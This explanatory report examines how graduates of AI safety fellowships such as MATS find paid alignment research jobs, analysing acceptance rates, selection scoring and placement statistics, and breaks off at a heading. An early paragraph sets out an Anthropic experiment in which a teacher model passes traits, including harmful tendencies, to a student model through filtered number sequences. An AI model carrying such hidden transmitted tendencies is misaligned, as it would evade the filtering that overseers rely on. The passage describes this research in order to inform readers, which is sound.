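# How quickly graduates of AI safety training programs find paid alignment research jobs

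## What are these programs, and what counts as landing a research job?

Technical AI safety research, or alignment research, aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. The UK AI Security Institute, in *The Alignment Project*, describes the aim as systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Some researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches an answer (interpretability). Others test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its users (AI control), or look for ways to help people check work that is too hard for them to judge unaided (scalable oversight).

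Much of a junior researcher's job is designing, running and writing up experiments. In one such experiment, fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. Anthropic reports that harmful tendencies pass between models in the same way, that strictly filtering the numbers does not stop this, and that the effect appears only when both models share the same base model.

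Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, pay for much of the work directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ technical safety teams. Governments run their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Universities employ PhD students and postdocs on the same questions. Nonprofits rely largely on philanthropy. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, has a grant of more than $70 million over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's giving in this area at about $409 million in 2025, nearly seven times the $60 million given by the next funder on its list, though Coefficient's total also covers policy work and training programs. Some funds combine these sources. The Alignment Project pools over £27 million from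 British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and from charities. It pays up to £1 million, occasionally more, for a single piece of research.

Someone with a physics degree or five years in software usually has no work that these employers could use to judge them as a safety researcher. Senior researchers are scarce and can each supervise only a few juniors, so hiring on a hunch is risky. A fellowship gives people a few months of a senior researcher's attention and a finished piece of research to show employers. LASR Labs, which runs a 13-week fellowship in London, promises participants "a published result and evidence that you can do research". The older route is a doctorate, but BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* generally does not fund a Master's or PhD because for most people neither is the most direct way in. In *New talent is coming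 to AI safety. What happens next?*, 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, law, policy and other professions described moving into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

### The usual sequence

Most people start with reading and discussion. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, about eight people and a facilitator discuss the main research areas on a video call. The course assumes only a basic idea of how language models learn. BlueDot names the fellowships as a next step.

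People who need engineering skills can next attend a coding bootcamp such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), where participants work through set programming exercises in pairs. They build and train a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models), study reinforcement learning (training by reward), write tests of model behavior, and finish with a week-long project of their own. Admission requires an application form, a coding assessment and an interview.

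Part-time research under a mentor gives people their first experience of the job. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, with mentors from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and many universities. It does not require research experience, and people can do it alongside a degree or a job. It is volunteer work, according to *Mentor*, a 2025 recruitment listing.

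The next group is full-time fellowships. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that had 631 alumni by the time it advertised its winter 2027 cohort. The figures below are for one recent or upcoming round of each program.

| Step | Example | Length | Format | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | BlueDot Impact | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Online, small groups | None; the course is free |
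| Coding bootcamp | ARENA, October–November 2026 | 4–5 weeks | In person in London, about 30 places | No stipend; free travel, housing and food |
| Part-time mentored project | SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, typically 5–20 hours a week | Remote | None |
| Full-time fellowship | MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | Mostly in person, Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Junior post | Researcher or research engineer at a company, nonprofit or institute | Usually open-ended | Employment | Salary |

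Fellowships vary a lot in length and pay. Astra, which the Berkeley research center Constellation runs, lasts about five months and pays $8,400 a month, plus up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*. LASR pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and its participants work in teams. AI companies also run fellowships, such as the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, whose pilot was scheduled for September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

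Few people go through these programs in sequence. MATS accepts people with no background in AI safety, and some ARENA graduates go straight to engineering jobs at Apollo Research, METR or the UK AI Security Institute. Others take the programs out of order. One former MATS fellow wished they had attended MATS a year later, because by then ARENA had taught them more machine learning. Another did a part-time research camp and an introductory course after MATS. A program's published figures may therefore cover graduates at quite different points in the sequence.

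### Inside a fellowship

MATS starts matching applicants with mentors before the program begins. Applicants first choose one or more broad research areas, and those who advance apply to individual streams, each a research agenda under one or more mentors. MATS compares this stage to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may then have interviews, work tests or coding assessments. Astra pairs fellows with mentors after they arrive. The host organization pitches projects, and each fellow agrees on one with a mentor. LASR participants spend the first week critiquing and ranking candidate projects, and staff then sort them into teams of three or four.

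MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that ten-week cohort. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and more contact by message. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most of them weekly to help with strategy, obstacles and grant applications. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan around the middle of the program and present their results at a symposium at the end. The August 2025 symposium had ten talks and a poster session covering every fellow's project. One alumnus complained that the proposal and a five-minute talk had taken quite a bit of time away from research.

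The extension begins about two weeks after the symposium. Fellows who did well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research with continued mentorship, and MATS accepts roughly 80% of applicants. The stipend is $7,680 a month for the winter 2027 cohort. A recent extension cohort had 70–80 fellows, according to MATS's *Extension Program Manager* job advertisement. A large share of MATS fellows therefore keep receiving stipends after the 12-week fellowship ends, and can receive them for well over a year in total.

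Fellows typically leave with a paper and a person willing to vouch for them. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 about what they had gained from the program, 32 respondents cited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The survey was voluntary and drew the more engaged and successful alumni, so these counts overstate the program's benefits. The reference still matters in a field this small. Astra asks applicants for at least two references and encourages them to include someone from Constellation's own network, which is hard for anyone who hasn't already worked with such a person. Sometimes the mentor is also the employer, as with Aryan Bhatt, who says in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* overview that he worked under Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, and then joined Redwood,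 where he now runs a team.

### What counts as a job

In the strict sense, a paid role is a salaried research job. A placement rate is the share of a specified group of graduates who hold a specified kind of position on a specified date. Time to first paid role is the number of months from a specified starting point to the first day of that role. Programs often publish a placement rate without specifying the kind of position.

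In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS put interns and permanent researchers in the same category, "Working/interning on AI alignment/control". Independent research had a separate category, but the headline figure combined the two. When asked what they were doing, some alumni described a first year of graduate school, a return to an existing PhD, or founding a company. LASR writes in the announcement for its winter 2027 round that graduates "work in AI safety/security", and in the next sentence mentions alumni who do safety research within their PhDs. MATS counts a fellow finishing an extension as having "secured their next career step" if they have a job at a frontier company, an academic position, funding for independent research, a new organization, or further research to go on to.

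Grants are the hardest case to classify. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 and require recipients to work full-time on the transition, so recipients can look like employed safety researchers. But BlueDot says that the grant "is not a salary" and that the agreement creates no employment relationship. It also expects recipients who find a full-time role to return any remaining money, which suggests that the grant is not itself such a role. The word "salary" does not settle the matter either. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, a three-month program in AI governance, pays fellows a "salary" of £12,000 but would not usually be called a junior post.

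A funder who wants to know how much safety research its money produced has good reason to count researchers on grants as well as those on payrolls, since both may do the same experiments. But grants run out, and their holders have to win new ones. One MATS alumnus, who had been applying for safety positions for years, wrote that living on short-term grants had proved too stressful. For a newcomer who wants to know whether they can make a living in the field, a year of grants is quite different from a year of employment.

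### When the clock starts

There are at least three sensible moments from which to time a career change.

- The **decision clock** starts when someone decides to move into the field.
- The **admission clock** starts when a program offers them a place.
- The **completion clock** starts when the program ends.

Programs mostly measure from the completion date, because they know it and can send a survey a few months later. MATS, for instance, checked on the fellows of its spring 2024 extension about five months after the program. Usually only the person who made the decision knows the decision date, and even they may be unsure exactly when it was.

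The starting point for measuring time to a job can change what a figure means. At the end of its eighth run, ARENA found that six participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, all due to start within four months. All six had their offers before the bootcamp began, so ARENA's teaching did not get them those jobs, even though the placements look very fast when measured from completion. Measuring from admission would have shown this, since the time to an offer might have been zero months or less.

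Time to first paid role can be measured only for graduates who eventually got one. An average of those times leaves out graduates who are still looking or have gone back to their old profession, and it tends to look shorter when more of the slow cases drop out.

### One career, six answers

Ruth is a hypothetical software engineer. The program dates in this example are real, except for the MATS offer date, which is invented. On October 1, 2025, she decides to move into alignment research. She keeps her job while taking BlueDot's six-week course in the evenings and doing a SPAR project from February 16 to May 16, 2026. She skips the bootcamp because she already knows machine learning. She applies to MATS by the June 7 deadline for the autumn cohort, receives an offer on August 1, and starts on September 28, sixteen weeks after the deadline. The stipend for that cohort is $5,000 a month, and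 the main program ends on December 4, 2026.

Two weeks later, on December 18, she begins a six-month extension. She has no job offer when it ends on June 18, 2027. A grant supports her through the summer while she interviews, and on October 1 she starts as a salaried researcher at a nonprofit.

Under the strict definition, Ruth lands a research job on October 1, 2027. Under a loose definition, which counts any full-time, funded safety research after the main program, she lands one on December 18, 2026, the day the extension begins.

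| Clock starts at | Strict: first salaried research job | Loose: any full-time funded safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to change career (October 1, 2025) | 24 months | 14½ months |
| Admission to MATS (August 1, 2026) | 14 months | 4½ months |
| End of the main program (December 4, 2026) | 10 months | ½ month |

The longest correct figure for this person's time to a job is 48 times the shortest, depending on how the end of the program and a research job are defined. Other definitions give other figures, such as three and a half months from the end of the extension to the salaried job.

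Placement rates differ in the same way. If a program surveys Ruth in March 2027, she is on the extension, and if it surveys her in August, she is on the grant. Both times, she counts as placed under the loose definition but not the strict one. By November 2027 she meets both definitions, so a program that first surveyed her then could accurately report her as employed.

The right number depends on who is asking. The 24-month figure is of little use to MATS, because a year had passed before Ruth's fellowship began. It is the one that mattered to Ruth in October 2025, when she was deciding whether to start at all, though it makes the wait look financially harder than it was. She had her old salary until September 2026 and a stipend or grant for nearly all the time after that. That financial security depended on the offer in August. If MATS had turned her down, neither the admission clock nor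 the completion clock would have started, and she would not appear in any of its placement figures.

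## How hard is it to get into a program?

MATS made 126 offers on 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort, an acceptance rate of 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Some smaller programs have rates near 3%. The rate depends a lot on which applications a program counts, and individual chances vary so widely that the average fits few applicants.

### MATS's acceptance rate since 2022

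MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave both figures in the discussion under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The 4.3% rate is based on everyone who submitted the first stage of the application. Kidd puts the rate at about 7% among people who completed every stage.

Three more cohorts have started since then, in winter, summer and autumn 2026. For winter 2026, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 1,296 completed applications, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) lists 117 offers among applicants who took a coding test, so the offer rate was at least 9%. yeedrag's *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that one unsuccessful applicant that winter had heard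 the rate was 8%.

| Cohort | Applications counted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Not specified | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | First stage submitted | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025 | Every stage completed | About 7% |
| Winter 2026 | Completed applications (1,296) | At least 9% |
| Summer 2026 | All applications (2,203) | 5.7% |
| Summer 2026 | Applicants who reached the final stage (804) | 15.7% |

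These rates are hard to compare because MATS rebuilt its application process before summer 2026. Until then, applicants wrote a separate application for each research stream they wanted, and each stream reviewed its own applicants. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours on the whole process, including 13 on stream applications, and got one work test and no offer. Many people presumably gave up partway. Kidd's 4.3% acceptance rate implies about 2,280 first-stage applicants for the 98 fellows of summer 2025, but MATS counts only 1,454 completed applications for that cohort.

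For summer 2026, MATS asked for stream applications only from people who had passed two earlier stages. The first form took much less work, so the 2,203 applicants in 2026 are more comparable to the 2,280 people who started an application in 2025 than to the 1,454 who finished one. Measured that way, the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. The 2025 rate is 7% if only finished applications count, but comparing that with 5.7% sets people who finished a long form against people who filled in a short one. A smaller mismatch is that the 2026 figure counts offers, some of which people may decline, while Kidd doesn't specify whether he counts offers or fellows. He also gives no number of applications for 2022. The steep drop in the acceptance rate came before summer 2025, and the 2026 figure does not continue it.

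The number of places has also grown. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, and MATS made offers to twice as many people in summer 2026. According to MATS (2026), it also began running three cohorts a year in autumn 2026, so the number of places per year is growing faster than the size of each cohort.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

The details of the 2026 selection come from an overview by MATS (2026), dated May 10, 2026, and the 31 short analyses that go with it. These documents appear to be internal work, since they draw on five cohorts of application records, mentors' ratings and alumni data, and recommend changes for the next round. But they are unsigned and hosted on a general web-hosting service, not MATS's own site. One technical note refers to a file of instructions for Claude, so an AI model probably did some of the analysis.

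The commentary doesn't always match the tables. For instance, the author writes that applicants in the compute infrastructure track passed most stages at a higher rate than those in the empirical track, but the table shows that 25% of compute applicants reached the final stage, compared with 38% of empirical applicants. The counts look more reliable. Dividing the 98 fellows of summer 2025 by the 1,454 completed applications gives 6.7%, which is consistent with the 7% that Kidd had given months earlier.

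Selection had three stages.

**Stage 1** was a form where applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and ticked the research tracks that interested them. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants went through.

**Stage 2** removed the most people. Language models graded each applicant's materials against rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental research and attracted three quarters of applicants, MATS combined the grades into a composite score between 0 and 4:

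Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS grades technical execution as a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). It multiplies the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it comes from an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it is only distantly related.

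That multiplier can lower a career changer's score a lot. An imaginary physicist might have grades of 3 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills, with a technical execution score of 2.7. Her composite is 2.9 if a language model classifies her research as directly relevant, but 2.3 if it classifies it as distant. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026), empirical applicants who reached the final stage averaged 2.46, and most of those who failed Stage 2 belonged to a group that averaged 1.78. The physicist would therefore score well above the average finalist or somewhat below it, depending on the classification.

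About 600 people advanced on the composite. Others got in by different routes, and 804 reached Stage 3 in all. MATS looked at three of these routes:

- MATS let 14 people through because they had scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them as people they would take. They ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way.
- Another 133 got in because they seemed a good match for particular streams. Mentors ranked 22.
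- The pool included 23 trainees of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Fourteen of them had failed Stage 2, and mentors ranked eight of those. They ranked five of the nine who had passed.

The last group is small, and Nanda's separate process may account for most of its success. Still, the composite score did not distinguish the trainees mentors wanted from those they didn't. It is unclear from these figures whether the score misses something Nanda sees or Nanda prefers people he has already taught. Mentors ranked none of the other 892 empirical applicants who failed Stage 2, but they hardly saw those applications.

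In **Stage 3**, the 804 applicants chose specific streams, and 519 of them got at least a work test, an interview or a similar response from mentors. Mentors then listed 189 people they would accept. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waitlist.

Applicants could choose several tracks, so the rows below overlap and the offers add up to more than 126.

| Track | Applicants | Reached Stage 3 | Mentors ranked | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
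|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2 |

About 85% of the offers went to applicants who had selected the empirical track. Mentors ranked 11% of theory applicants and 9% of empirical applicants, but only about half of the ranked theory applicants got an offer, compared with nearly three quarters of the ranked empirical applicants. This may be because the theory streams had fewer places.

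### What the selection predicts

The composite score predicts fairly well which applicants mentors will want. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* (2026) reports that, among all empirical applicants, there is an 82% chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The 82% figure overstates the score's accuracy, because applicants below the cut had almost no chance to impress a mentor. Among applicants who reached Stage 3, the figure is 68%.

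Mentors ranked 29% of applicants in the top fifth by composite score, several times the average rate, compared with 8% of those in the next fifth and between 1% and 3% of those in each fifth below that. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization was a stronger signal than any other type of reference. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that mentors ranked 15% of people who had applied before and 6% of first-timers.

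Mentors also want different skills. Interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skills, while streams on control and oversight favored software engineering and soft skills, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026). Machine-learning engineering has the largest weight within technical execution, yet it did not help predict whom mentors would rank, and fitting the weights to the mentors' choices made its weight negative. A single score is a compromise between streams, so an applicant who suits one stream very well can still score poorly overall.

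Fellows' performance after they arrive is much harder to predict. Until 2026, MATS used a standard coding assessment from the company CodeSignal, and applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. On the same scale as before, the test rated between 0.70 and 0.78 as a predictor of admission in three successive cohorts. But among the fellows who got in, coding scores had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

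That conclusion may be too strong. MATS used the test to choose fellows, so most of the people it can compare scored well, and a narrow range of scores can hide a relationship that would be clear across all applicants. The samples are also small, between 57 and 71 fellows per cohort, so chance could hide a modest positive correlation. The data do support a narrower conclusion, that mentors can learn very little from a higher coding score among people good enough to get in.

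MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) repeats the exercise with coding scores, education, experience and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' grades. Together, these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings across three cohorts. The paper summarizes this as less than 25%, though two of the three figures are higher. But with up to nine predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, a regression will explain some of the variation by chance. The usual statistical correction for this reduces the figures to roughly zero, a quarter and an eighth. So application data explain at most about a quarter of the variation, and possibly much less.

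The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors grade fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission, but one general impression accounts for 60% to 80% of the differences in scores, according to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*. A mentor who thinks highly of a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything.

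Measures that don't depend on mentors' opinions give mixed results. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports no clear relationship between 87 applicants' composite scores and their results on a work test designed by Anthropic, though these applicants, too, had already come through selection. Application data did better at predicting who would later publish, according to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026). Reviewers' grades for an applicant's publication record helped most. The paper tests its predictions on the same small groups used to build them, so they would probably be less accurate for new fellows.

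This suggests that MATS can identify applicants who are unlikely to succeed but struggles to rank the good ones. According to the predictive analysis, fine-grained ranking within the top fifth is largely guesswork. A strong applicant's rejection from MATS is therefore weak evidence about how they would have done as a fellow.

### Other programs

Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, says it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programs accept 1% to 5% (Pivotal Research, 2026). It planned a cohort of about 25 people for the third quarter of 2026, which would mean about 800 applications at a 3% acceptance rate. The main form should take most people less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose. Shortlisted applicants then record a short video interview, do a task for a mentor and have a personal interview.

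A short application form by itself lowers the acceptance rate, because more people apply. Pivotal's 3% acceptance rate and MATS's 5.7% are therefore not enough to conclude that Pivotal is nearly twice as selective. Someone who spends 22 hours applying to MATS has probably thought harder about whether they are a plausible candidate than someone who spends 90 minutes applying to another program.

In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal staff offer a calculator for deciding whether applying is worth the time. It multiplies the chance of acceptance by what the applicant would gain from the fellowship, then subtracts the value of the hours spent applying. In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting in. The fellowship would pay her £7,500, she values its other benefits at £8,000, and she would give up £3,000 of part-time work, so acceptance is worth £12,500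 to her. Two percent of that is £250, which is more than the £80 value of the four hours she would spend applying, so she should apply. In another example, a professional has a 10% chance but would have to give up a £16,000 job, and applying is not quite worth the three hours it would take.

One commenter objected that many applicants have next to no chance while a few have a very good one, so a low average should discourage ordinary applicants. The MATS figures support this. The commenter added that people trying to enter the field might otherwise spend the time on a different application with better odds. That seems right, and it makes the calculator too generous for anyone already sending out as many applications as they can manage.

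Many research fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026). Weronika Żurek, then a fellow on Astra's fieldbuilding track, took the figure from her own research, which she said was unpublished but coming soon. She also expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from these programs in 2026, but doesn't show how she arrived at the number. In a later comment, she said she hoped to publish further work within weeks that would put the figures in context. As of early December 2026, no fuller study supporting either figure appears to be public.

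Żurek's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 is plausible if it includes large part-time programs. Kidd gives SPAR's latest intake as roughly 300 people, about three times a MATS cohort. Two rounds of that size in a year would supply about a quarter of Żurek's total. The total probably counts completed fellowships rather than people, so someone who does SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn would count twice. It also doesn't measure how many of those fellows are ready for a job.

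Żurek also reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If so, these programs leave places empty when too few applicants meet their standard, and a rejected applicant may not have lost out to a stronger candidate. But Żurek thinks that programs also reject many promising people more or less at random, because reviewers with thousands of applications can spend little time on each. She adds that two similar-looking programs, such as Astra and MATS, may want quite different profiles.

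Because people apply to several programs, their chance of getting into at least one is higher than any one program's acceptance rate. Ten applications at 3% each would give about a one in four chance of an offer if the decisions were independent. But programs look for many of the same strengths, so the actual chance is lower for most people and higher for a few.

### Does a lower acceptance rate mean stronger fellows?

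Kidd wrote in the comments on his post that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, replied that the opposite was obvious to him. He thought the median fellow had gotten weaker over the last few cohorts, and that by the end of the program half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. When pressed on what he meant by quality, he said he was thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone.

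Kidd responded that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3%, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all consistently improved. Habryka answered that his argument assumed a falling acceptance rate. As a program becomes more attractive, he argued, more people try to look like the applicants it wants, and its tests become less reliable. Citing his essay *Paranoia*, he compared this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones.

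Habryka is right that a lower acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that fellows are stronger. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places one year and 2,000 apply the next, but the extra 1,000 are all weak applicants. The acceptance rate halves and the fellows are no stronger. Fellows get stronger only if the number of strong applicants grows faster than the number of places, and MATS's places roughly doubled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026. One participant in the comments on the Pivotal calculator guessed that acceptance rates had stayed about constant for two years because programs had expanded along with interest. Pivotal went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If the participant is right, the best fellows have probably become stronger, while the weakest fellow admitted is about as good as before.

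Kidd's other evidence also has problems. Mentors' ratings of fellows did not rise between summer 2024 and winter 2026, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. They averaged 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher stayed between 25% and 35%. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind. Flat ratings also don't show that quality was flat, because mentors may expect more of fellows each year and the mentors themselves changed. Coding scores may well have gone up, but they didn't predict how well fellows did.

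By the end, the two disagreed less about the facts than about what makes a good fellow. Kidd accepted that a growing number of mentors mainly want people who can run machine-learning experiments well, and that this probably explains the ratings. He thinks this change is good, and he rejected the claim that half of fellows can't explain the risk. Habryka cares little about extra machine-learning skill. He believes MATS is drifting toward what the richest employers want, and he holds those employers, the AI companies, responsible for much of the danger.

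The coding data give Habryka some support. In the winter 2025 and summer 2025 cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from mentors for alignment with the mission (correlations of −0.29 and −0.33). The correlation was weaker in winter 2026 (−0.14). The groups are small and the author ran a dozen such comparisons, so one or two of these results could be due to chance. But all three correlations are negative, and selecting on the test may have given MATS slightly less of what Habryka values.

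Habryka asked whether MATS had each mentor's ratings over time. Comparing ratings from the same mentors across cohorts would avoid the problem of the group of mentors changing, but not the problem of rising expectations. The published analysis gives only cohort averages.

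## What share of graduates go on to work in AI safety?

The share is usually reported as about 80%. MATS and Constellation both advertise figures close to that, and Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found the same share in more than 600 alumni profiles. Of these sources, only MATS's 2024 alumni survey has a published response rate, and its results are consistent with a true share anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the nonrespondents were doing. None of these figures is limited to salaried research jobs.

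### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Two fifths had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, two fifths a master's and one fifth a PhD. The headcounts below are calculated from the percentages MATS published.

| Current work | Share of respondents | People |
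|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on AI alignment or control | 49% | 35 |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% | 21 |
| Working or interning on AI capabilities | 1.4% | 1 |
| Anything else | about 21% | 15 |

The 78% that MATS led with is the sum of the top two rows. The top row, at 49%, covers safety teams at AI companies as well as nonprofits and institutes. It also includes internships, so the share of respondents with a lasting job is lower than 49%.

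Some answers are hard to categorize. MATS's examples of what alumni were doing include one who was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time program, and another who was a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS does not say which answer each selected.

In a sample this small, a few people can change a percentage considerably, as in the capabilities row, which covers work on making models more powerful. MATS originally reported five people, or 7%. It then found that two of them should not have been in the survey because they had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, and that two others had first answered in September 2024, too late for the data behind its statistics. That left one person out of 72. Including the two late answers gives 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argues that this would mislead because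 several other alumni also answered late. The category's boundary is also unclear. According to MATS, one of the three gave a job description that began "Alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and every new model needs it whether or not anyone does safety work on it.

In the MATS survey, about 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that is about 25 people, or 35% of respondents. Some of these jobs may have been outside AI safety.

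The survey contains at most 25 accepted offers, but 35 people were working or interning in alignment, so at least ten must have found their positions another way or left the question blank. Some could have founded their own organizations or been hired by a mentor without a formal interview. The other 46% of respondents had either not applied for anything or not got past a first round. Some people have little reason to apply, such as those two years into a PhD. Because MATS reports the two groups together, the 46% can't be used to estimate how often applicants fail.

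Another answer suggests that many alumni had not settled. When MATS asked what support would be valuable at their current career stage, 39% (about 28 people) chose job recommendations. Only 16 respondents were outside the 78% whom MATS counted as working on alignment, so at least 12 people in that 78% wanted help finding a job. Some may have had a good job and wanted a better one, but independent researchers are more likely to have wanted this help, since their grants run out.

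### How far the missing answers could move the result

The 72 alumni who answered the survey were 46% of about 157, so about 85 did not answer. The survey has no data on what the others were doing, but their number limits how much they could change the total.

The true share who worked in alignment is between 36% (56 out of 157), if only the people in the top two rows did, and 90% (141 out of 157), if all of the 85 did too. For the top row alone, the range is 22% (35 out of 157) to 76% (120 out of 157).

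| What counts as working in alignment | Respondents only | If no non-respondent did | If non-respondents were half as likely to | If every non-respondent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, internship or independent research | 78% | 36% | 57% | 90% |
| Job or internship | 49% | 22% | about 35% | 76% |

Neither extreme is realistic. Some non-respondents surely had safety jobs and were too busy to reply. But people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey for the program that brought them into it, and those whose plans failed may not want to write about it. MATS's survey did reach a few unhappy alumni, including one who wrote that the program had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community. The true share was probably lower than 78%. The column that assumes non-respondents were half as likely to work in alignment is a guess, but it shows that even a moderate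 difference between respondents and non-respondents would lower the headline figure by 21 points.

MATS could have narrowed this range a great deal without another survey, because most people's employers are public information. When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey data were incomplete, and would publish the results separately. Such research would largely solve the problem of missing answers, but MATS would still have to decide what counts as working in AI safety.

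### Where the 80% comes from

MATS wrote in a recruitment post for its summer 2026 cohort that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. MATS counted 446 fellows at that point. The post doesn't include a method, a date for the count or a definition of working directly in AI safety.

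Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports a slightly different version of the claim, that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The two versions could describe quite different results, partly because this one leaves out the 2025 cohorts, who have had the least time to find a job. "Went on to work" could also include someone who spent a year at a safety nonprofit and then moved to a bank, while "now work" excludes them. If it does include such people, graduates who leave the field don't lower the share.

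By the second half of 2026, MATS's home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gave a lower figure of 75% for the share of alumni working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It listed 631 participants since late 2021.

If both percentages cover every participant to date, the 80% is about 357 people out of 446 and the 75% is about 473 out of 631. That is 185 more participants but only 116 more people in the field, so about 63% of the newest participants would be in the field if nobody from the older group had left. Rounding could shift this by several points either way. The lower figure doesn't show that MATS fellows are finding it harder to get jobs, because many of the 185 had only just finished the program and others were probably still on extensions. The difference could also come from a change in who counts as an alumnus, or from the wording, which replaced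 "AI safety/security" with a list of three areas.

The share depends most on how MATS counts extensions. According to the recruitment post, about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. If being on an extension counts as working in AI safety, about 75% of a cohort that has just finished the main program counts before any employer has hired anyone. If it doesn't, the newest cohorts pull the average down sharply, because most of their members can't be in a job yet. MATS does not specify which rule it uses.

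The share of graduates working in AI safety might cover many kinds of career, as the alumni profiles on the MATS home page show. One alumnus heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute, and several are researchers at Anthropic. Another is described as an undergraduate working with Redwood Research. A fourth profile is of a founder who contracted for the evaluation nonprofit METR, co-founded a company that builds automated attacks on models, and has since started a different company. A count of people working in AI safety might reasonably include all of these alumni, but a count of salaried research jobs would leave some out.

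### The 2025 survey

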